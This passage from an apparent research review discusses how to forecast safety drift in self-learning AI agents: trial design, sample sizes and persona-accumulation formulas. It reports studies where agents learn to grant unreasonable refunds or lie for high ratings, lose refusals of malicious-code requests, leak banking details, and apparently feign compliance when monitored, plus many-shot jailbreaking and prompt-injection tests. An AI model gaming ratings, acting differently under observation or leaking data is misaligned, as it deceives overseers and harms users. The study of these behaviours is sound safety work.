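Giving several copies of a system identical inputs is also useful, because any differences among them are then due to chance. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools. They point out that the same task can produce the expected update in one run, a different update in another and none in a third. A single run therefore shows only one of several possible outcomes, even when the tester controls everything else.

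### Where the inputs come from

The simplest inputs are scripted, so every copy gets the same sequence and the tester knows the right answers. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) generated a timeline of facts about each fictional user, including when each fact was true, and then had a language model write the chats and emails that mention them. The roughly 380 test questions come directly from the timelines. Most memory benchmarks start with the conversations and extract the answers afterwards, which is more error-prone. Spencer cites an audit that found errors in 6.4% of the answer key for one widely used benchmark.

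A scripted user can't react to what the assistant does, however. If the assistant refuses a request in session 3, the scripted user carries on in session 4 as if the assistant had helped. The trial then lacks the feedback loop that makes learning systems hard to forecast.

Recorded data has the same weakness, and its content may change over time for reasons unrelated to the system. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent with memory through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, covering January 2000 to August 2001. The agent's violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated over the period. Violations by an agent with no memory also accumulated, because Enron was approaching collapse and its emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. Without the second agent for comparison, a researcher would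 have attributed the effect of these changes in the emails to the first agent's memory.

A language model can restore the feedback loop by playing the user, reading each answer and reacting to it. In one trial in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B played both the customers and the customer-service agent. Its instructions required each customer to open with one calm sentence and never ask directly for a refund, although many real customers do. When one model plays both sides, the customer and the agent may also have the same blind spots. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users in their honesty experiments may lack the noise and inconsistency of real people. Starting from real conversations, as in deployment simulation, can narrow this gap.

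Some systems choose their own tasks, and a trial must let them do so. In the Absolute-Zero training method, for example, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Trials of such systems do not need a realistic user, but the systems can explore only what the trial environment contains.

Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system may also explore differently once it recognises that it is being tested. Liu and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment that offers some evidence for this concern. It compared models' answers in a "monitored" evaluation and an "unmonitored" deployment. Most models passed, but some advanced reasoning models showed moderate signs of feigning compliance under observation. A learning system has more chances to notice that it is in a trial, because each artificial customer can leave an entry in its memory.

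### Feedback and the length of the trial

Feedback can come from a fixed rule, a simulated person or the system's own reflection. Absolute-Zero uses a fixed rule, running the code and checking the result. Rule-based feedback is consistent, but it rewards only what the rule covers, and a rule that checks whether code is correct doesn't cover safety.

Simulated ratings can cover more cases, but the tester's instructions may determine the outcome. The appendix to *Your Agent May Misevolve* includes instructions for a simulated customer who wants a drone to do something it can't do. The customer must give a score of at least 0.9 if the agent lies about this and at most 0.2 for any other answer, including an honest one. An agent that learns from these scores will presumably learn to lie. That would show that an agent can learn to lie through its memory, but it would be weak evidence of how often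 real customers reward lying.

In SEABench, Das and colleagues tell the agents whether they have completed a task but never show them their safety scores. This prevents the agents from learning from the safety test. However, the agents also don't receive the complaint a real user might make after an assistant leaks a bank account number, so the trial may overstate how long unsafe behaviour lasts.

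A short trial can give the wrong answer even if it is otherwise realistic. Spencer compared memory designs after three weeks and nine weeks of simulated history. One design, which keeps a summary of limited size and removes material when space runs out, scored 94% at three weeks, ahead of a graph-based design. By nine weeks, its recall of early material had fallen from 96% to 72%, while the graph-based design had risen to 90% and overtaken it. Rescoring all the answers with a judge model from a different family also showed the advantage shifting towards the graph-based design over time for all six simulated users.

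The same could happen with any memory with a fixed capacity. For instance, a trial of Claude Code that ends when the notes index has 150 lines can't show what happens once the index passes its 200-line limit.

### Measuring on a disposable copy

To measure behaviour, the tester pauses learning, copies the instance, tests the copy and deletes it, then lets the original continue, so that the original never learns from the test. Each test request also needs its own session, because otherwise it becomes part of the context for the next. A trial can also record internal activity, as researchers have done for persona drift along the "Assistant Axis", but a behavioural profile still requires tests of behaviour.

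To test how an agent's behaviour changes as its memory grows, Al-Tawaha and colleagues build the memory from the agent's first $\ell$ interactions, make it read-only and run a fixed set of test requests, or probes. They then repeat this with a larger $\ell$. Because the probes stay the same, a change in the results can't come from a change in the requests. They also run each probe on the same model without memory. They count a violation as memory-induced only if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without it is safe, and they can trace the unsafe content to something the agent retrieved.

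Tracing the content matters because outputs are random, so two runs can differ by luck. In SEABench, 514 of 3,435 paired attempts failed only for the agent that had learned, and 242 failed only for the one that hadn't. Counting just the first group would suggest that learning caused failures in 15% of attempts, while subtracting the second group leaves 8%.

It is just as important to let the system resume learning after the measurement, because an unsafe note might spread into other notes or a later correction might remove it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence about whether fixes last once learning resumes. They argue that a score at the end of a trial can't show whether someone repaired the cause of an unsafe event or only stopped the event.

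### How many prompts a measurement needs

The standard error of a measured failure rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true rate and $n$ the number of prompts. For 200 prompts and a rate of 5% it is the 1.5 percentage points given earlier, so a reading of 7% is unremarkable even if nothing has changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each measurement needs about

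$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

prompts. For a rise from 5% to 7% that is about 2,200. With only 200 prompts, the smallest rise from 5% that the test would reliably detect is to about 13%.

The formula assumes fresh prompts each time. Reusing the same prompts requires fewer of them because each prompt acts as its own control. If 3% of the prompts go from pass to fail and 1% go from fail to pass, for the same net rise of two points, about 780 prompts are enough. But the result applies to those prompts and may not hold for others. Al-Tawaha and colleagues, who reuse their probes, acknowledge this limit in their own figures. They drew one of their probe sets from requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, so the rates on that set don't measure how common violations are in ordinary use.

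Adding more prompts doesn't fix scoring errors. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a language model to judge answers, and it agreed with human annotators on about 91% of 855 cases. The disagreement, about 9%, is larger than many of the changes a trial needs to detect. Comparing two measurements removes most of the bias if the judge's error rates stay constant. But if the system starts to write longer answers and these confuse the judge, a change in style will look like a change in safety. It is better to avoid judges where possible. For OpenClaw-type agents, the same researchers planted unique strings in credential files and counted a violation whenever one appeared in a reply, a new file or the tool log.

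The best way to divide a fixed number of prompts among trajectories depends on what the trial is for. Suppose true failure rates differ between trajectories with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the tester can run 10,000 prompts at each stage. Testing 50 trajectories with 200 prompts each gives the average rate with a standard error of about 0.5 points. Testing 5 trajectories with 2,000 prompts each gives it with a standard error of about 1.4 points. The first plan is much better for estimating what usually happens, but it measures each trajectory less precisely. Forecasting a single instance requires at least some trajectories that the tester has measured closely.

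### When nothing bad happens

If each of $n$ independent trajectories has probability $p$ of a bad outcome, the chance that none has one is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, since $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. So if a trial of $n$ trajectories produces no bad outcomes, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three.

A trial with 300 clean trajectories still leaves open a rate of up to 1%, which is 10,000 instances in a product with a million users. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trajectories. Measuring one trait with 2,200 prompts at 20 points along each of 300 trajectories already takes 13.2 million prompts, so clean trials on a convincing scale need a lot of compute.

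The limit applies only to the inputs tested and the length of the trial. Three hundred uneventful trajectories of 50 sessions can't show how the system would behave in session 200 or against an attacker. The trajectories also have to be independent, and copies that branch off late from a single trajectory aren't, because they share most of their history. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that even if every trajectory in a trial ends up somewhere harmless, rare inputs could still lead to another attractor, a region of states where trajectories settle.

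### Gradual and sudden change

Trials need repeated measurements to show whether behaviour changes gradually or suddenly. Forecasters can extrapolate a gradual change from its recent slope, but a sudden change may have no earlier slope, so they have to estimate the chance of whatever triggers it.

| Trial | Models | Learning | Measurements | Shape of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | Qwen2.5-7B, Base and Coder versions | 200 training steps | 400 requests every 10 steps | Gradual |
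| Shao and colleagues, customer service | Qwen2.5-72B | 100 rounds with customers | 10 queries every 10 rounds | Sudden |
| Shao and colleagues, coding agent | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3 rounds on 50 coding problems | 160 requests, before and after | Unknown |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | Agents with eight memory designs | Increasing numbers of interactions | Fixed probes at each length | Upward trend |
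| Das and colleagues | Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, GPT 5.6 Luna | 5 tasks in each of 48 sequences | 5 safety tests after the last task | Unknown |
| Liu and colleagues | 11 models | None (memories prepared in advance) | 40 cases, with and without memory | Unknown |

*Your Agent May Misevolve* gives the clearest examples of both shapes. "Misevolution" is the paper's term for self-improvement that goes wrong without an attacker. In one trial, Shao and colleagues trained two small models with Absolute-Zero and tested them on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The share of safe responses drifted downwards in both models. The coding problems invented for training contained nothing explicitly harmful, so filtering the training data would have given no warning.

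The decline between measurements was small compared with the measurement error. At a safe rate of about 65%, a test of 400 requests has a standard error of 2.4 points. Shao and colleagues also tested models that the method's developers had released, before and after self-training. Safe responses fell from 64.0% to 59.5% for the 7B Base model and from 70.5% to 63.5% for the Coder model. If the 200-step runs lost about as much, the safe rate fell by roughly a third of a point from one measurement to the next, far too little for the test to detect. The curves in the paper are smoothed fits, and smoothing can make a series of small steps look like a steady decline. The results are good evidence that the safe rate declined without collapsing, but weaker evidence that it declined steadily.

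Frequent measurement helps when change is gradual. If the decline is linear and the measurement errors are independent, fitting a line to 20 measurements estimates the total fall about twice as precisely as comparing the first with the last. But a forecast for one trait may not hold for another. The released Coder model's HarmBench score fell by 7 points, while its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6%.

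The customer-service agent kept its weights fixed and learned only through memory. Its behaviour looked stable until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. The lie-rewarding customer whose instructions appear in the appendix would have rated a refund poorly, so this trial presumably used customers with different instructions. It is therefore hard to judge how easily they were pleased.

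Each measurement in this trial used only 10 queries. If the true rate of unsafe answers were 20%, there would be an 11% chance of seeing none, so the rate could have been rising for some time before round 60. The paper's appendix also describes the preference for refunds as developing gradually. The log makes a sudden change plausible, but it covers a single run. A better test would copy the agent at round 50, then give half the copies the rewarded refund and the other half the same request with a low rating. If only the first half collapsed, that would establish the rewarded refund as the trigger.

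Suppose the trigger is real and has a 2% chance of occurring in each round. The chance of a collapse within 20 rounds is then $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%, however well the agent seems to be working today. No amount of testing on the current profile would improve that forecast, but information about future customers would, and so would a note in the memory that already links refunds to ratings.

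Averages can hide sudden changes in individual agents. Suppose many agents each jump from 0% to 90% unsafe behaviour at a random time, and a third of them have jumped after 20 rounds. Their average rises smoothly to about 30% by then, although each agent is at either 0% or 90%. A good forecast for one agent at round 20 would put a third of the probability near 90% and the rest near zero.

This complicates the results of Al-Tawaha and colleagues, who found that memory-induced violations tended to rise with the number of past interactions. Their rate is an average over probes, and the result on a single probe may switch from safe to unsafe as soon as one particular note enters the memory. When they shuffled the interactions, they found that the accumulated content mattered more than the order. A forecaster may therefore be able to work from what is in the memory without reconstructing how it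 got there. The refund case may be an exception, since the early reward could have changed what the agent did next, and so what it later remembered.

### Trials that compare only before and after

*Your Agent May Misevolve* reports its largest drop in refusals for SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from past work. After three rounds of distilling, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. A 45-point drop on 160 requests is far outside measurement error, but its cause is less certain because the "before" test used a one-line instruction and the "after" test added a long prompt telling the model to learn from previous successes. When Shao and colleagues kept the same memories but told the model to treat them as reference only, refusals rose to 66.9%. The wording around the memories therefore accounts for some of the drop. A comparison with irrelevant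 memories of the same length would help to isolate the effect of what was in the original memories.

SEABench has better controls. Each agent works in a simulated personal assistant's workspace with emails, calendars, and financial and health records. It attempts five tasks, up to three times each, while it can modify itself, and then takes five safety tests with learning switched off. A paired agent that never modifies itself takes the same tests. Across three models and three kinds of modification, the agents that had learned failed 316 of 720 safety tests (44%), and the paired agents failed none. Learning also raised task completion from 36% to 47%.

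The unmodified agent's failure rate of zero is largely a product of the design. Das and colleagues first kept only safety tests that the unmodified agent passed. An automated search then rewrote the tasks to find cases where the modified agent failed and the unmodified one didn't. Across all the candidates the search generated, the modified agent failed 32% of the time and the unmodified agent 24%. Even this smaller gap comes from tasks that the search was pushing towards failure, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary users.

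The search can also produce odd requests. In one published example, Grok 4.3 had written itself a permanent rule to include full insurance identifiers in administrative output. In the later test, the user asked for a casual dinner message to a friend that included member IDs and "the specific banking details", and the agent supplied an account number. The rule may well have contributed, but the user had asked for the details. SEABench is good evidence that useful updates can cause later failures. Forecasters can't get base rates or a time course from it, because nobody measured safety between the five learning tasks.

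In version 1.5 of their risk report, Liu and colleagues tested 11 newer models on the memory scenarios from the misevolution study. In each of the 40 cases, 10 in each of four fields, the model receives a prepared list of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In customer service, ten of the models gave unsafe answers in at most 1 case without the list and in at least 9 with it. The effect was smaller in finance, where models given the list answered unsafely in 0% to 60% of cases.

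Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any field, with or without the memories. By the rule of three, 40 safe answers out of 40 would still allow a risk of up to about 7.5%, if the cases are a random sample of some larger set. The models didn't build up the memories themselves, so the experiment measures how they respond to a given state, not how often or how quickly an instance would reach that state in use.

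Another trial in the same report was closer to deployment and had a different result. OpenClaw agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could edit their own core instructions in response to what they read. Liu and colleagues then gave the instructions that one agent had written for itself to four models and tested each with 30 attacks that hide commands in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often on all four models than with the original instructions. The success rate fell from 53% to 33% for the weakest model, but by only one case in 30 for two of the others.

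The samples are small, and all of them depend on one learned file. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the agents read, since 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook were about safety awareness. On a network full of posts about getting round restrictions, the same agents might have got worse.

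## Forecasting from a formula for accumulating evidence

The simplest forecaster to build from trial data is a formula with a few parameters. In the clearest example, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's answers shift as examples of a behaviour accumulate in its context. This covers only one way a model can change, through the context of a single session.

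In their main experiment, the context holds up to 128 short exchanges. In each one, a user asks whether the assistant would say a given statement, and the assistant answers yes or no as, for instance, a psychopath would. The researchers took these answers from a dataset, not from the model. They then ask the model a new question of the same kind and record the probability it gives to the psychopath's answer. The set-up imitates many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of an assistant behaving badly. Typically, the probability changes little over the first few examples, then rises quickly and levels off near 100%.

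### From examples to log odds

Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that the assistant in this text has the persona ($c$) and that it doesn't ($c'$). By Bayes' theorem the odds after seeing the context $x$ are the odds beforehand times a likelihood ratio, so in logarithms

$$\ln\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \ln\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

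The first term on the right is a constant, $b$, and it is negative if the behaviour is unlikely at the start. The second is the evidence. If every matching example carried equal weight, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. Earlier work on long contexts suggests that later examples count for less, so the model takes the contribution of the $n$-th example to shrink as $n^{-\alpha}$. Adding up the contributions gives

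$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\,n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = gN^k, \qquad k = 1-\alpha,$$

and the forecast is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + gN^k, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+gN^k)}}.$$

(These are the signs in the paper's final formula. An earlier equation there puts a minus in front of both terms, which under the usual definition of the logistic function would make the behaviour rarer as examples accumulate.)

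*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) provides some independent support for the shrinking contributions. It finds that in repeated games the updates of Llama 3.1 70B start at about the right size and later become too small. The formula describes output probabilities, so it would be equally useful if the model held no literal beliefs and nothing inside it resembled Bayesian reasoning.

The paper also covers activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards or away from the persona. Steering with strength $m$ adds $am$ to the log odds, where $a$ is another fitted constant, so it has the same effect as changing $b$.

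### Dating the crossover

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log odds reach zero. Setting $b + gN^k = 0$ and solving for $N$ gives the crossover point,

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{g}\right)^{1/k}.$$

With invented values of $b = -6$, $g = 1.5$ and $k = 0.5$, the probability starts at 0.2% and the crossover comes at $(6/1.5)^2 = 16$ examples. The first example adds 1.5 to the log odds, and the sixteenth adds only 0.19. The table shows this curve between one with $g$ 10% lower and one with $g$ 10% higher.

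| Matching examples | $g = 1.35$ | $g = 1.5$ | $g = 1.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| 9 | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| 16 | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| 25 | 68% | 82% | 90% |
| Crossover point | about 20 | 16 | about 13 |

After four examples the curves differ by only a point or two, too little to detect reliably with 200 test prompts, but their crossovers range from 13 to 20 examples. The exponent $1/k$ magnifies any error in $b/g$, especially when $k$ is small. At $k = 0.25$, the same 10% error in $g$ would put the crossover about a third too early or half too late.

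Suppose a tester knows $k$ exactly, measures the behaviour with 200 prompts after four examples and another 200 after nine, and fits $b$ and $g$ to the results. Sampling error alone then gives a 95% range for the crossover of roughly 11 to 22 examples. In practice, both $k$ and the formula are also uncertain.

Other fields have had the same problem with S-shaped curves. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) explains that early data reveal a lot about the initial growth rate but very little about the midpoint or the ceiling. In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues fitted a model to Spain's COVID-19 epidemic and concluded that forecasters can't date the peak precisely before it arrives but can give probabilities for different outcomes. The persona formula has an advantage over an epidemic model because its ceiling is fixed at 100%.

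Forecasting a probability at a given horizon is also safer than forecasting a date. If the three values of $g$ in the table are equally plausible, the forecast for 25 examples is the average of the three probabilities they give, 80%, which is close to the 82% from the middle curve. But if all instances run the same model, they probably share an error in $g$, so forecasts for a thousand of them could all be too high.

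### What a correlation of 0.98 establishes

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the researchers tested 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, at each of 29 steering strengths, and averaged the results over 100 random sequences per combination. They then fitted four parameters to each persona's 725 averages.

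The formula's predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the personas, and its predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B (0.98 overall and 0.91 for crossovers) and Gemma-2-9B (0.97 for both). Correlations this high from such a small formula are good evidence that change within a session can be orderly.

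Correlation is a poor measure of forecast accuracy, though, because it ignores errors that shift or stretch all the predictions together. In the invented example, the curve with $g = 1.35$ has a correlation of 0.99 with the true curve over the experiment's 25 context lengths, even though its crossover is 25% late. The correlation is high because most of those lengths are well before or after the jump, where both curves are close to 0% or 100%. The correlation for crossover points has the same weakness, because a forecaster that put every crossover 25% late would still score 1. Bigelow and colleagues do not report calibration or a comparison with the no-change forecast.

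The choice of held-out data matters even more for forecasting. In each round, the researchers removed about three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the complete curves at the remaining strengths, up to 128 examples, and then predicted the missing curves. The fit therefore included data from late in the context at strengths just above and below the missing ones, and the test did not require predicting the second half of a conversation from the first.

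The test resembles one realistic task. Suppose a tester has recorded complete curves for many copies of an assistant in controlled trials, and a new instance starts out between two of them. The tester could then use the formula to fill in the new instance's curve. But Bigelow and colleagues chose the steering strength themselves, whereas a provider would have to estimate how inclined the new instance already is.

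Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, ran a test much closer to forecasting, though on toy models. They trained small networks on artificial sequences and compared four formulas, including a Bayesian relative of the persona formula in which the evidence grows in proportion to $N$. When they fitted each formula to the whole curve, all four had typical errors of 2.7% to 2.8% of the average value, and the Bayesian one was marginally the worst. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the errors differed more than twofold: 4.9% for the Bayesian formula, 6.2% for a power law, 8.1% for a logistic curve and 11.4% for a bounded power law.

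On seven real models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the same four formulas again fitted about equally well, with average errors of 16% to 17%. The toy results suggest that this tie is weak evidence about which formula would forecast best. The persona formula should also be tested on forecasts, for example by fitting it to the first 8 examples and scoring its probabilities at 16, 32 and 64. There may sometimes be few examples to fit before the model's behavior shifts. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model that Bigelow and colleagues tried, began to match the personas after only a few examples.

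### Averages and single conversations

Each of the 725 values is an average over 100 sequences, and the researchers say they aimed to capture population-level behaviour. As in the controlled trials, the average could hide much more abrupt changes in single conversations.

Psychologists have met the same difficulty, and *Slow or sudden* reviews it for learning in animals. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analysed 25,280 learning curves from people practising cognitive tasks. Textbooks describe such learning with a single smooth power law, but a series of separate power laws, joined at transition points, explained the individual curves significantly better. Because this result comes from people, it is only a reason to check whether the same is true of language models.

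In the invented example, suppose $b$ varies between conversations with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because some users' examples are more persuasive or some openings make the model more resistant. A conversation one standard deviation above the average crosses over at about 7 examples, and one equally far below crosses over at about 28. The average curve also rises only about two-thirds as steeply in log odds as the individual curves. A provider that fitted the formula to averages would therefore expect each conversation to change more gradually than it does. To forecast a single conversation, the provider would have to estimate that conversation's own $b$ during the session.

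### Evidence that points both ways

All the examples in the persona experiment supported the same behaviour. In an ordinary session some turns push towards a behaviour and others push against it. The paper's derivation does suggest how to handle this, because it starts by counting the examples that conflict with each hypothesis. With $n_+$ examples for the behaviour, $n_-$ against it and $N = n_+ + n_-$, it leads to

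$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + gN^{k-1}(n_+ - n_-).$$

With the same invented parameters, 64 examples for and 36 against give a probability of 14%. An equally reasonable formula accumulates the evidence on each side separately and then subtracts, $b + gn_+^k - gn_-^k$, which gives 5%. The two formulas are identical when $n_-$ is zero, so we cannot use the persona data to choose between them.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) began to study mixed evidence in *Belief or Circuitry?*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words that traced random walks on two hidden networks, a grid and a ring, and varied the share of each. They then fitted a formula of the same type, with a separate evidence rate for each network. The grid's crossover came later as the share of ring material rose, which they attribute to competition between the two hypotheses. Dilution may explain part of the delay, since a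 context that is half ring contains only half as much grid material as one that is all grid.

Coin flips are a cleaner test because the correct answer is known. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly follow Bayes' theorem and that their errors come mainly from their starting probabilities, which here would mean an error in $b$. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven models 100 flips one turn at a time and also found errors in the size of the updates. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100%. Smaller models could also behave quite differently when given the same flips in a single prompt. So a value of $g$ measured on one model, or with one way of delivering the examples, may not hold for another.

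*Elicitation Matters* (2026) finds that the same observations in a different order can leave a model in a different final state, which no formula based on counts alone can reproduce. One way to account for this is to give older observations less weight. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, showed models 100 rolls of a die whose favoured face changed halfway through, and ran a similar test with continuous numbers. In every case, the best-fitting description gave older observations less weight.

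Fading can change the forecast completely. Suppose each example adds 0.5 to the log odds and all earlier evidence shrinks by a tenth at each step. The accumulated evidence then levels off at 5. With $b = -6$ the probability never goes above 27%, however long the session lasts, whereas in the persona formula any positive $g$ produces a crossover eventually. (Zhang and colleagues let the starting belief fade too, in which case the behaviour would still take over. A tendency that training has put into the weights presumably doesn't fade like that.)

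Scripted examples also leave out the feedback in a live session, where the assistant's own replies enter the context. Most of those replies will be examples against the behaviour while it is rare, and examples for it once it is common. If models treat their own replies as evidence, a session might settle into showing the behaviour either rarely or often, and a chance early reply could have a large effect on which. This is speculation, but a trial that let the model write its own answers would test it.

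Many behaviours aren't a choice between two answers either. Bigelow and colleagues tried a task with three labels, in which the model had to learn scrambled names for positive, neutral and negative sentences, and the held-out correlation was 0.96. But there were still only two hypotheses, the normal labels and the scrambled ones. In *Stories in Space* (2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues had a model rate a story for happiness, sadness and four other emotions after each sentence, and the ratings rose and fell with the plot. They explain that evidence accumulation is harder to model directly in free text because it varies enormously with the particular text. A forecaster for ordinary conversation would need to estimate how much each message counts, and for which behaviour, before adding up the evidence.

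### Memory and weight updates

With stored memory, the main difficulty is deciding what $N$ counts. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) compares putting the full history of past findings in the context, retrieving the few most relevant items, and using a memory system that extracts and consolidates them. If an assistant has stored 100 matching examples and loads them all, the invented formula gives a probability above 99%. If it retrieves only the nine most relevant, the probability is 18%, however many more it stores. A system that condenses the examples into one general rule has no obvious $N$, and that rule might affect the model more than all the examples it came from. The formula would have to count the evidence that reaches the context on each request, so the forecast would depend on the retrieval method.

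Arora and colleagues found mixed evidence for treating a weight update as a change in $b$, like steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour relative to the base version, but enough examples still brought it out. In the invented example, lowering $b$ from −6 to −9 would delay the crossover from 16 examples to 36 without preventing it. In Arora and colleagues' toy models, however, training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs changed more than the starting probabilities, and all four formulas fitted worse as the amount of this training increased.

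*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. The researchers had frontier models edit the weights of a small model to make it do a simple task, such as naming opposites, with no examples in the prompt. On the original prompt wording, the edits by Claude Fable 5.1 worked about as well as 16 examples in the context (88.5% correct against 89.3%). When the prompt was reworded as a question and answer, the edited model's accuracy fell to 13%, while the unedited model with examples in its context still scored 89%. A small update made by ordinary gradient training scored 48%. These were deliberate edits for narrow tasks, very different from the gradual updates to a deployed product, but they show that an update can be as effective as 16 examples for one wording and have almost no effect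 for another, which no single change in $b$ can describe.

A tester could check how far the idea holds by measuring the whole curve before and after an update, under several wordings, and fitting $b$, $g$ and $k$ each time. With 10 context lengths, 200 prompts at each and four wordings, that is 8,000 prompts per behaviour for each version of the weights. If only $b$ changes, and by the same amount for every wording, the tester can update the forecast by adjusting that one number. Otherwise the old curve can't be used to forecast behaviour after the update.

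## Forecasters trained on past behaviour and on update data

The persona formula uses only the number of matching examples in a session. A trained forecaster can use anything the tester recorded, such as the notes in an instance's memory or the wording of the latest message, and it learns from past trajectories how much each matters. It needs many recorded trajectories, and it may fail on an instance unlike those it was trained on.

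### Turning trajectories into training data

Each stretch of a trajectory becomes one row of training data. If a tester measures the shop's assistant after each of 50 sessions, that one trajectory provides 49 rows for a horizon of one session and 30 rows for a horizon of 20. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the best total on a proper score $S$ (in the version where lower is better):

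$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i S\big(F_\theta(s_i, x_i, h_i),\; b_i\big).$$

Here $s_i$ is whatever the tester recorded of the state, $x_i$ the coming inputs, $h_i$ the horizon and $b_i$ the later profile.

The tester knows an instance's coming inputs in a trial, but nobody knows them in deployment. A forecaster trained with these inputs can estimate what happens if an instance gets the security audit, while one trained without them learns an average over whatever work the trial contained. In the earlier example, half of the 200 copies went through an audit, so a forecaster trained without the inputs would give a new shop assistant a 21% risk instead of 5.8%. Weighting each audited row by 0.2 and each ordinary row by 1.8 would restore the real mix of one audit in ten, but the tester has to know that mix. The tester could also try to predict the inputs. *Before You Say It* (2026) defines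 a task of this kind, in which a language model uses a person's past conversations to describe the intention they are likely to express next.

Instead of training a forecaster, one can run the system ahead and count how often a behaviour appears. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines a predictive monitor as a program that takes the history of inputs and outputs and gives the probability that a chosen pattern, such as a broken rule, will appear within the next $k$ steps. The simplest version samples several continuations and reports the share that contain the pattern. It assumes no new input after the first step, which suits an agent working alone better than an assistant in conversation. For a learning system, the equivalent is to copy the instance and run the copies with simulated users. Running 20 copies for 20 sessions each would estimate a 5% risk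 with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That takes 400 sessions for one rough forecast, whereas most of the work for a trained forecaster happens before it is used.

### What can stand for the state

Alamdari and colleagues use the transcript as their record of the state. This record is complete if only the context changes, because the text and the fixed weights and settings determine the probabilities of the next output. For an assistant like Claude Code, the notes folder serves the same purpose between sessions and is much shorter than six months of transcripts. Neither record is enough once the weights change, since two instances could then respond differently to identical text.

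Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, depend on the weights as well as the text. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, used Qwen3.5-9B's activations on a prompt to forecast its average activations over the answer, before it had produced the first word. They trained on up to 500,000 prompts with four sampled answers each. They then took classifiers that recognise behaviours such as deception from the activations of real answers, and applied them to the forecast activations to check that these carried information about behaviour. With one of their forecasting methods, this approach predicted behaviour better than using the prompt's activations directly in all four groups of behaviours, though sometimes only slightly.

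Two of the methods forecast a distribution of answers, and both made it too wide. The forecast variance was 1.3 to 1.5 times the observed variance on new prompts from the same source, and 1.5 to 2.0 times on prompts from two other sources. So calibration got worse when the inputs changed, even though the model was frozen and the methods forecast only one answer ahead.

He and Jiralerspong also found that the answers of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B could be forecast from the activations of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, almost as well as from their own. One reader could therefore serve many systems, but the result also suggests that the forecasts depend mostly on the prompt and very little on what is peculiar to the model that answers. When a system learns through its weights, the forecaster has to detect what is peculiar to each instance.

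### Splitting the data

Holding out rows at random is a common way to test a trained model, but it gives the forecaster an unfair advantage when the rows come from trajectories. Neighbouring 20-session forecasts share most of their sessions, so if one row is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the forecaster can score well by recognising the instance. All the rows from one trajectory, and from any copies that share part of its history, should therefore be on the same side of the split.

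A provider that wants to use the forecaster on new kinds of customer must also hold out whole types of user, and one that wants to use it on the next release must hold out whole versions of the system. These tests are harder than holding out trajectories, so scores will usually be lower.

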